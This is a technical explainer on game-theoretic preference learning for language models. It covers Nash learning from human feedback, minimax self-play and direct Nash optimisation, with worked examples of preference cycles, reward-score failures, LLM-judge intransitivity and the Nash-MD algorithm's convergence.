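# Training language models to win comparisons: Nash learning from human feedback, minimax self-play and direct Nash optimisation

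## What is being optimised when a model is trained to win comparisons?

Nash learning from human feedback trains language models on comparisons between pairs of answers. Most methods of this kind turn the comparisons into a numerical score for each answer, then train the model to produce answers with high scores. Nash learning, and close relatives such as minimax self-play and direct Nash optimisation, don't use a score. They train the model to produce answers that do well in comparisons with those of any rival model. Because the rival can change during training, this is a two-player game. The goal is a Nash equilibrium of that game, meaning a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

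The methods are used for alignment, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) loosely describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* as a guarantee that a system will produce what its user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception or manipulation. Pre-training doesn't provide this guarantee, because it only teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text. Human judgements supply the missing training signal, often as comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score one.

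Researchers call the model a policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution.

### The usual pipeline

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on demonstrations of good answers, which gives them a reference policy μ. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator, human or machine, to mark the better one. On these labels they fit a reward model r(x, y), a network that gives each single response one score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a win a logistic function of the difference in scores:

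P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one unit higher than its rival has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores three units higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. In the last stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ μ). The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from μ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Nash Optimization* that this penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

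Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective in a single stage. The penalised objective has an exact solution, π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels when one takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another:

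r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log[π*(y | x) / μ(y | x)] − β log[π*(y′ | x) / μ(y′ | x)].

Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. Developers can minimise it directly on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. However, Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which μ puts all its probability on two responses and the data contain only wins for the first over the second. A policy that shifts probability to a third response, which is absent from the data, can still minimise the DPO loss. Under RLHF the KL penalty rules that policy out, because μ never produces the third response.

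### From a score to a game

RLHF and DPO both assume that each response has a score and that these scores explain the comparisons. The game-based methods drop that assumption, chiefly because no set of scores can express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a function P(y ≻ y′ | x) that takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns the probability that the annotator prefers y to y′. Developers can train it by maximum likelihood on the same labelled pairs, without the Bradley–Terry formula.

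The theory requires little of this function beyond antisymmetry, P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). Swapping the two responses must swap their win probabilities, so a response compared with itself scores one half. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, note that language models used as judges exhibit position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. This bias violates antisymmetry unless the judge's verdicts are averaged over both orders.

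Without scores, the worth of a response depends on what it comes up against. Its win rate against an opponent policy π′ is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over responses y′ drawn from π′. Averaging again, over the policy's own responses and over prompts x from some distribution ρ, gives the win rate of one policy against another:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with x ~ ρ, y ~ π(· | x), y′ ~ π′(· | x).

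One could now fix an opponent and maximise the win rate against it. Some methods do, but the answer then depends on which opponent one happened to choose. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set a harder target:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The formula scores each candidate π by its win rate against the rival π′ against which it does worst, then selects the candidate with the highest score. This is a two-player game in which each player picks a policy without seeing the other's choice and receives its own win rate as payoff. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum.

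In games of this kind, picking first is no disadvantage if both players may randomise, even though the opponent can respond. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. By the theorem, the max-min and the min-max are the same number, called the value of the game. Antisymmetry makes this value one half. To see why, let v be the best win rate that the first player can guarantee. The players have identical options, so the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. By the theorem, these two limits are equal, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2.

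If both players use π*, each wins half the time and neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) showed that such a solution exists for every antisymmetric table of preferences over finitely many options, however many cycles it contains, if the chooser may randomise. Language models meet this condition because they sample their responses. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to any compact and convex set of policies, where convex means that every weighted mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set.

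Training rarely reaches the equilibrium exactly, so one needs to measure how far a policy is from it. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the duality gap, also known as exploitability. For a single policy π, this is the highest win rate that any opponent achieves against π, minus the lowest win rate that π has against any opponent. These two win rates add up to one, so the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, and it is zero at equilibrium.

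### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The remaining probabilities follow from antisymmetry, P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y).

| Probability that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The preferences form a cycle, so a rival can beat any policy that always gives the same response. The rival beats "always A" 60% of the time by answering C, "always C" 70% of the time by answering B, and "always B" 80% of the time by answering A. The exploitabilities of these policies are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. A developer who kept retraining against the latest winner would cycle through the three responses forever.

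Now let the policy choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, all of them positive. At equilibrium no response may win more than half the time against this mixture, or a rival would simply use that response. The mixture's win rate against itself is one half, and it is also the average of the three responses' win rates against the mixture, weighted by a, b and c. If none of the three lies above one half and their average is one half, each must equal one half. For A this means

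0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c = 0.5.

Subtracting 0.5(a + b + c) = 0.5 leaves 0.3b = 0.1c, so c = 3b. The same step for B leaves 0.2c = 0.3a, so a = 2b. The probabilities must sum to one, which gives 6b = 1 and the equilibrium A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2. A direct check of each response against the mixture confirms it:

- A wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B wins 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
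- C wins 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

C gets the largest weight even though A has the best average record. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, A wins about 57% of the time, while B and C each win about 47%. But if the policy used A more often, a rival could win more than half the time by answering C. No rival can do that against the equilibrium mixture. A rival can still do it against the uniform mixture by answering A, so that mixture's exploitability is about 0.13, which is lower than that of any single response but above the equilibrium's value of zero.

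The objective therefore maximises the policy's worst-case win rate across all opponents. In the example, the equilibrium policy ties with every response and every mixture of them. It would beat only responses that it never uses. If a fourth response D were added that loses to each of the others 90% of the time, the equilibrium would stay the same and beat D in 90% of comparisons. "Trained to win comparisons" therefore slightly overstates the result, and an equilibrium policy may well have a lower win rate against a particular opponent than a policy built to beat that opponent.

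The unusual behaviour comes from the cycle in the preferences. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium consists of that response alone, as Dudík and colleagues point out. If Bradley–Terry scores explain the preferences, the highest-scoring response beats the rest, so an unrestricted policy settles on that response whether it is trained to maximise the score or to win comparisons.

Most implementations add one ingredient from the standard pipeline. Munos and colleagues charge both players a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, so that the first player's payoff becomes

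P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The second player's penalty has a plus sign because whatever lowers one player's payoff raises the other's. With these penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium, called the regularised equilibrium, which balances winning against staying close to μ. It is near an equilibrium of the original game when τ is small and almost identical to μ when τ is very large.

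### Whose preferences the game contains

Munos and colleagues interpret P(y ≻ y′ | x) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. But a training run needs judgements on new pairs of responses at every step, far more than people could give. So even in experiments on methods named for human feedback, the preferences usually come from a trained model or from a language model prompted to compare answers.

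Munos and colleagues propose to obtain preferences by prompting a language model with a question such as "which answer do you prefer, answer 1 or answer 2?", then refining the model with supervised learning on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues allow preferences to come from a model trained on stored preferences, a prompted model or a person in the loop. Rosset and colleagues use GPT-4 as the source of preferences and decline to distinguish human from AI feedback. In their recent re-implementation of the same method, Tsai and colleagues have GPT-4o or a large open-weight model rate each response against a rubric, and use the ratings as a proxy for win rates. No person labels anything during training, and the annotator model does not compare two responses directly.

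The equilibrium is defined by the preference function P used in the game, so every guarantee that follows is relative to P. If P comes from GPT-4's verdicts, the theory describes a policy that no other policy beats when GPT-4 is the judge, and any claim about what people prefer needs separate evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

Voting theorists studied this equilibrium before it was applied to language models. They were dealing with cycles, in which one majority can prefer candidate A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 studied a way to resolve these cycles by picking the winner by lottery, with the odds set so that no other candidate or lottery beats the result on average. Voting theorists call these maximal lotteries. Swamy and colleagues call the same solution a minimax winner, and also credit Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1973).

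Machine learning researchers came to the problem of learning from comparisons through search engines. A search company can show a user a blend of two rankings and see which one attracts more clicks, which yields comparisons but no absolute grades. In 2009, Yue and colleagues formalised this as the "dueling bandits" problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most of the early work assumed that some option beats all others. Dudík and colleagues thought this assumption too strong, partly because a population of users can have cyclic preferences even if each user is consistent. They proposed the randomised solution, which they called the von Neumann winner, and extended it to settings where the best choice depends on context by treating each policy as an option to be compared with the others. Their simplest algorithm runs two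 copies of a learning procedure against each other, but its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies. Two further algorithms need time and memory that grow only logarithmically with that number, provided that a classification routine can search the policies for them.

Reinforcement learning from comparisons developed alongside this work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues (2017), the paper most people now cite as the origin of RLHF, still used that name. Its method learned a reward from the comparisons, as nearly all others did for years.

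Wang and colleagues joined the two lines of research in 2023 by showing that finding a von Neumann winner in a task with many successive decisions reduces to a game that researchers already knew how to analyse. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment, and the players affect each other only through the annotator's comparison of the outcomes. If that comparison depends only on the final states, running two ordinary learning algorithms side by side is enough, rewarding each when its outcome is preferred. Text generation meets this condition if the finished response counts as the final state, but the paper's efficient algorithms are for much smaller problems than training a language model.

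Three papers then brought the idea closer to use in large models. In December 2023 Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, released the first version of their paper, which described the KL-regularised game and an algorithm, Nash-MD, that they tried on text summarisation. In January 2024 Swamy and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research, followed with self-play preference optimisation (SPO). Their game has no KL penalty. They proved that a single policy playing against itself suffices, and ran their experiments on simulated control tasks instead of language. In April 2024 Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research published direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which replaces the reinforcement learning step with rounds of a DPO-like loss, and tested it on a language model with seven billion parameters. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*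 (2024), published a month later, takes its definition of the target from the dueling-bandits paper of 2015. Its method is abbreviated as SPPO, which is easy to confuse with SPO.

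## When does a single reward score fail to describe preferences?

A reward score is easy to train and use. The usual reason for giving it up is that preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score can represent. Munos and colleagues add two other reasons. Maximising even a perfectly accurate score can produce a policy that loses comparisons, and a fitted score depends on which responses the annotators compared.

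### Cycles

In the earlier example of three responses, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Suppose a developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them. The best fit gives A a score of 0.41 and gives B and C zero. It predicts that A beats each of the others 60% of the time, although A actually loses to C more often than it wins. A model trained to maximise this score always answers A, which loses to C in 60% of comparisons.

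In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) examine when responses can be scored so that the one the majority prefers in each pair gets the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. In a loop of three, A would have to outscore B, B outscore C and C outscore A, which is impossible regardless of how much data is collected or which formula turns scores into probabilities. Without loops or ties, the preferences put all responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease from the most preferred response to the least will work. Only loops of three need checking, since every longer loop contains one.

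Cycles don't require inconsistent people. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three people score three responses as follows.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Each person has a clear ranking, which a reward model could represent. But persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly chosen person therefore holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3, and the group's preferences form a cycle. A developer who could see the scores would call it a three-way tie, but sees a cycle because comparisons record only which response wins.

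Swamy and colleagues prove that, for some preferences and some reference policy, neither RLHF nor DPO finds the minimax winner. Their proof uses three responses, a uniform reference policy and preferences whose only minimax winner has the form (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2. For instance, if A beats B 60% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time, the minimax winner is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Scores can rank one response highest, tie two for highest or tie all three. Maximising the score then gives (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), up to reordering, and none of these has that form.

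This argument leaves out the KL penalty, which spreads probability more smoothly and could in principle produce (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). With a uniform reference policy, though, it cannot do so in the 60–70–70 example. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled comparisons ranks B first, C second and A last, so RLHF gives A the smallest probability at every strength of the penalty, whereas C has the smallest at equilibrium.

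### A high average score can lose

Scores and win rates can also diverge when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues take three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. These scores exactly reproduce the preferences, in which y₂ beats y₁ 90% of the time and y₃ 82% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 67% of the time. An unconstrained policy would always answer y₂, whether it maximised score or win rate.

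Now suppose that the policy must give y₁ exactly twice the probability of y₂, so it can't use the best response without using the worst one even more. The highest average score it can reach is (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73, with the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0). Always answering y₃ is also allowed and scores only log 2 ≈ 0.69. Yet in a direct comparison the policy that always answers y₃ wins with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99,

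which leaves 49/99 for the policy with the higher score.

The discrepancy arises because scores have no upper limit, but a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Doubling an answer's lead in score from three units to six raises its win rate only from 95% to 99.8%. A policy that mixes a few outstanding answers with many poor ones can therefore have a higher average score than a more consistent policy and still lose most comparisons with it.

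The constraint represents a strong KL penalty. Munos and colleagues imagine a policy that first decides how much probability to give y₃, then divides the rest between y₁ and y₂. If the reference policy divides that remainder two to one and changing the division is heavily penalised, the policy ends up close to the constrained set. The example is somewhat contrived, since an ordinary KL penalty applies to all three responses at once, and the margin of victory is only one percentage point. But it shows that even with accurate scores, the two objectives can disagree when something stops the policy from putting all its probability on the best response.

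Restricting the available policies can create a cycle among them even when the responses have an obvious order. In another example from the same paper, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. Three policies choose uniformly at random from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} respectively. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three have the same average, 5. Without the restriction, the best policy would always choose 9.

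### Scores depend on what was compared

When no set of scores matches the preferences, the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit depend on the distribution from which the compared responses came. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted model exactly predicts each response's average win rate against that distribution. The response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the top score. In the original A-B-C game, this can be any of the three responses, depending on the distribution.

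| Share of A, B and C in the data | Average win rate of A | of B | of C | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 57% | 47% | 47% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 52% | 28% | 56% | C |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 50% | 56% | 48% | B |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 (the equilibrium) | 50% | 50% | 50% | three-way tie |

They prove in general that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different scores. One way to get such a distribution is to pick a pair that the fitted model gets wrong and include one of its two responses more often. The old scores then no longer reproduce the averages, so the fit must change. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, unlimited data give the same scores whatever the distribution.

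This matters because training changes what the policy writes. Once it has learned to answer mostly A, new comparisons involve mostly A, and a reward model fitted to them favours C. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers need to relearn the reward model in each round of data collection, but could keep a preference model and add to it. Swamy and colleagues found that freezing the reward model partway through training consistently hurt performance on simulated control tasks. That fits the argument, although a frozen reward model can also fail because it has to score behaviour unlike anything in its data.

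Reward-based methods may avoid this problem by refitting the reward model often. At equilibrium all three scores are equal, so a reward model fitted to the policy's own samples does not push the policy away. Swamy and colleagues accept that RLHF or DPO may find the minimax winner, at least on average over training, if developers keep collecting fresh comparisons and refit often enough. They tested this kind of reward model on a small problem with three options and three groups of people, whose preferences were consistent within each group but cyclic when combined. The policy typically settled on a single option far from the minimax winner. Their self-play method found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes.

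Given unlimited data, an ideal preference model avoids the compromise because it takes both responses as input. It predicts, for each pair, the share of people who prefer one response to the other, and this share doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. With finite data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, a preference model is more accurate where comparisons are plentiful, so its predictions too depend on which responses were sampled. It also has to learn more values, because 100 responses have 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs. A developer with few labels may get better predictions from a slightly wrong model that scores each response than from a more flexible one that compares pairs.

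### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical answer. They assume that each labeller has a strict ranking of all n responses, and that at least three labellers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. In the simplest case every ranking is equally likely. They also treat the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeller fills first place with a probability proportional to the weights, then fills second place in the same way from the responses that remain, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds. In both cases, the probability that the majority preferences contain at least one cycle is at least

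1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Under the Luce model these constants depend on the number of labellers and the bounds.

The probability of a cycle rises so fast because a larger set of responses contains more triples that could form one. Three labellers can combine their rankings of three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate triples. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that none of these triples forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly drawing the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the populations had cyclic preferences.

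A language model can write an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so under these assumptions a cycle almost certainly exists among them. But the cycle may involve only responses too poor for any trained policy to use, and it doesn't affect the equilibrium if one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of such a winning response also falls as n grows, but much more slowly than the probability of having no cycle. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers, and the rate approaches 1/n for large panels.

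Because it uses the Luce model, the theorem also doesn't establish any cycles in the preference function of the whole population, which is the one Nash learning is meant to use. For two responses with weights λ and λ′, the model gives a preference probability of λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. Under this model, the population that the labellers come from therefore has no cycles, only ties where weights are equal. Cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population, and for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights they become increasingly unlikely as the panel grows.

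Direct evidence from people is limited. Swamy and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choices by individuals and a 1954 paper by May on groups. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data. Neither team's paper measures how often people's comparisons of language-model responses form cycles. Swamy and colleagues also point to high rates of disagreement among annotators, but the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement such as a 60–40 split between two responses. Detecting a cycle requires looking at the pattern of splits across three or more responses.

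Language models used as judges are easier to study. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two judges to compare the answers of three models at a time on the AlpacaEval instructions, a standard set of varied user requests. They showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% rate of cycles expected from tossing a coin for each comparison.

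Position bias explains part of this. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the two answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. Some violations remained even on instructions where the order made no difference, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge's criteria shift between comparisons when answers are of similar quality. Adding a checklist to the prompt helped slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased violations.

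The violations largely cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. When the judge saw both orders, no three of the 20 models beat each other in a cycle. Smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Training works on individual prompts, so the 4% to 8% figure is more relevant. But both judges are 2023 models, and the stronger one was far more consistent, so current judges may well do better. Xu and colleagues leave tests of other judges to future work.

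### If preferences are nearly transitive

One defence of reward scores is that such cycles are mostly weak or mostly noise. Weak cycles do little harm. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time, a policy that always answers A loses only 51% of comparisons even against C, its strongest opponent. Counting violations doesn't show how weak a cycle is, because a win rate of 49% counts the same as one of 0%.

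Noise is a more serious objection, because a preference model that reproduces a judge's mistakes will make the equilibrium policy randomise in response to them. A single score averages out some of these mistakes. When Swamy and colleagues randomly flipped preference labels in control tasks with a true underlying reward, their self-play method matched the reward-based baseline in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They had expected this, because their method didn't train a model that could average out the noise. *ELSPR* (2025) also treats intransitivity as a defect, and proposes filtering non-transitive judgements out of the data used to train judges.

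A single score can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers who each rank three responses. Two labellers rank them y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. A majority of three to two prefers y₃ to each of the others, so the equilibrium is to answer y₃ every time. But all five prefer y₁ to y₂, and these unanimous wins raise the score of y₁. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled comparisons puts y₁ first and predicts that it beats y₃ 58% of the time, though the true figure is 40%. A policy trained on these scores loses to y₃ in 60% of comparisons, just as "always A" loses to C in the cyclic game.

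Scores that put y₃ first exist in this example, but the standard fit doesn't find them. This counts against reward scores only if the developer's goal is to win majority comparisons. Every labeller ranks y₁ first or second, while two of the five rank y₃ last, so y₁ is arguably the better choice for the group.

If the Bradley–Terry model is close to correct and the policy can choose freely, both approaches aim at nearly the same policy, so the only reason to prefer the game would be that its algorithms train better. Some implementations of the game also discard cycles before training starts. Tsai and colleagues cite the theorem on Condorcet cycles as a reason to go beyond reward scores, but their annotator rates each response separately. Ratings can always be put in order, so the preference pairs built from them can't contain a cycle, and any improvement in those experiments must come from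 something else.

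## How does Nash learning from human feedback compute the equilibrium?

With three responses, one can find the equilibrium by solving a few equations. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium gradually, by repeatedly comparing sampled responses. Munos and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Nash-MD (MD for mirror descent). They prove that it converges when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every response. They also adapt it to neural networks, where the proof no longer applies.

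### The regularised equilibrium

Nash-MD searches for the regularised equilibrium, where both players incur a KL penalty, weighted by τ, for moving away from the reference policy μ. Below, P_τ(π ≻ π′) is the first player's payoff, which equals its win rate minus its own penalty plus its opponent's penalty.

Munos and colleagues include the penalties because a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy generates, and because developers may want to stay close to a policy they already know to be safe. The penalties also give the equilibrium a simple form.

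To find that form, suppose the opponent always uses π′. The first player then faces the same problem as in RLHF, except that the win rate P(y ≻ π′) replaces the reward score. The best reply is therefore proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ), leaving out the prompt x for brevity. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that the equation describes a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced to game theory in 1995. Players in such an equilibrium choose better options more often, but not exclusively. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, one can't read off the answer directly, as one can for the RLHF objective once the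 scores are known.

For the A-B-C game with a uniform reference policy, solving the equation numerically gives the following policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 52.2% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| Equilibrium without penalties | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

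The last column is calculated without the penalties. At τ = 0.1 the policy still favours A, which has the highest win rate against the reference policy, and a rival can exploit this slightly. At τ = 0.01 a rival can gain almost no advantage.

The equilibrium also limits how far the policy can move. The opponent could always reply with μ, which costs no penalty, and at equilibrium no reply earns more than one half. Rearranging that condition gives

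τ KL(π* ‖ μ) ≤ P(π* ≻ μ) − 1/2.

The equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy is therefore at least 1/2 plus its KL penalty. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the KL divergence is at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1 and 50 for τ = 0.01.

Munos and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists by applying a version of the minimax theorem for payoffs that are concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's. The equilibrium is unique because the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave, so there is exactly one best reply to each policy. Suppose two different policies, π₁ and π₂, were both equilibria. The only best reply to π₁ would be π₁ itself, which earns one half, so π₂ would earn less than one half against π₁. By the same reasoning, π₁ would earn less than one half against π₂. But these two payoffs must add up to one, so there cannot be two equilibria. Without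 penalties the argument fails, because a policy can have many best replies. For example, if all responses tie, every policy is an equilibrium.

### The Nash-MD update

One way to solve such games is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player adopts the best reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies. The average of a player's strategies over all rounds converges to an equilibrium, but the latest strategy may not. Fictitious play with a language model would require storing every past version of the network and generating text from all of them. Nash-MD needs only the current policy π_t and the reference policy μ.

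Each Nash-MD update has three parts, with a learning rate η that controls how large the change is:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, P(y ≻ π_t^μ).
3. Multiply the mixture's probabilities by the exponential of the scaled win rates: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

The mixture is geometric, meaning it averages the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. A response that is very unlikely under either policy therefore stays fairly unlikely under the mixture. The last part is a mirror descent step, which finds the policy π that maximises η P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π ‖ π_t^μ). The first term rewards π for being preferred to the mixture, and the second penalises it for moving away from the mixture.

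In the A-B-C game, suppose the reference policy is uniform and training starts from it, with τ = 0.1 and η = 1. The reference policy then has a weight of ητ = 0.1 in the mixture.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First update:** mixture | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against mixture | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| New policy | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| **Second update:** mixture | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
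| Win rate against mixture | 0.565 | 0.459 | 0.471 |
| New policy | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.313 |

The first update favours A, which does best against a uniform opponent, and treats B and C alike. By the second update, the opponent gives A as its answer slightly more often. This helps C, which usually beats A, and hurts B, which usually loses to A.

Repeating the update with the same learning rate takes the policy to 44.9% A, 19.2% B and 35.9% C. This is close to the regularised equilibrium but not exactly there, because the opponent, a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy μ, is always slightly nearer to μ than the current policy is. A smaller learning rate reduces the difference because it gives μ less weight in the mixture.

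### Why the opponent is a mixture

Ordinary online mirror descent, applied to the same game, uses almost the same formula:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Mirror descent still uses the mixture as the anchor, but the opponent is the current policy. In the example, the first update is the same as Nash-MD's, and the second gives 0.377, 0.309 and 0.314, each within 0.001 of the Nash-MD value. With η = 1, mirror descent also converges in this game, exactly to the regularised equilibrium.

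The case for the mixture therefore rests on proofs about games in general. The standard analysis of mirror descent guarantees only that the average of all policies converges, while the current policy may circle around the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues cite one proof, by Shani and colleagues (2024), that the current policy does converge under this update when the game has KL penalties. However, the speed in that proof, unlike the guarantee for Nash-MD, depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. This probability is tiny for a language model, because the probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments).

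### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues limits the distance from the equilibrium after each update:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η_t².

Each update removes a fraction η_t τ of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, but because the step has finite size, it can also add an error of up to 2η_t².

It begins with the mixture. Mixing in the reference policy reduces the distance to π*, apart from a correction for how far π* and the mixture each lie from μ:

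KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η_t τ [KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ)].

Next comes a standard inequality for mirror descent. It bounds the effect of the exponential step by comparing how the mixture and π* would each do against the same opponent:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) + η_t [P(π_t^μ ≻ π_t^μ) − P(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η_t².

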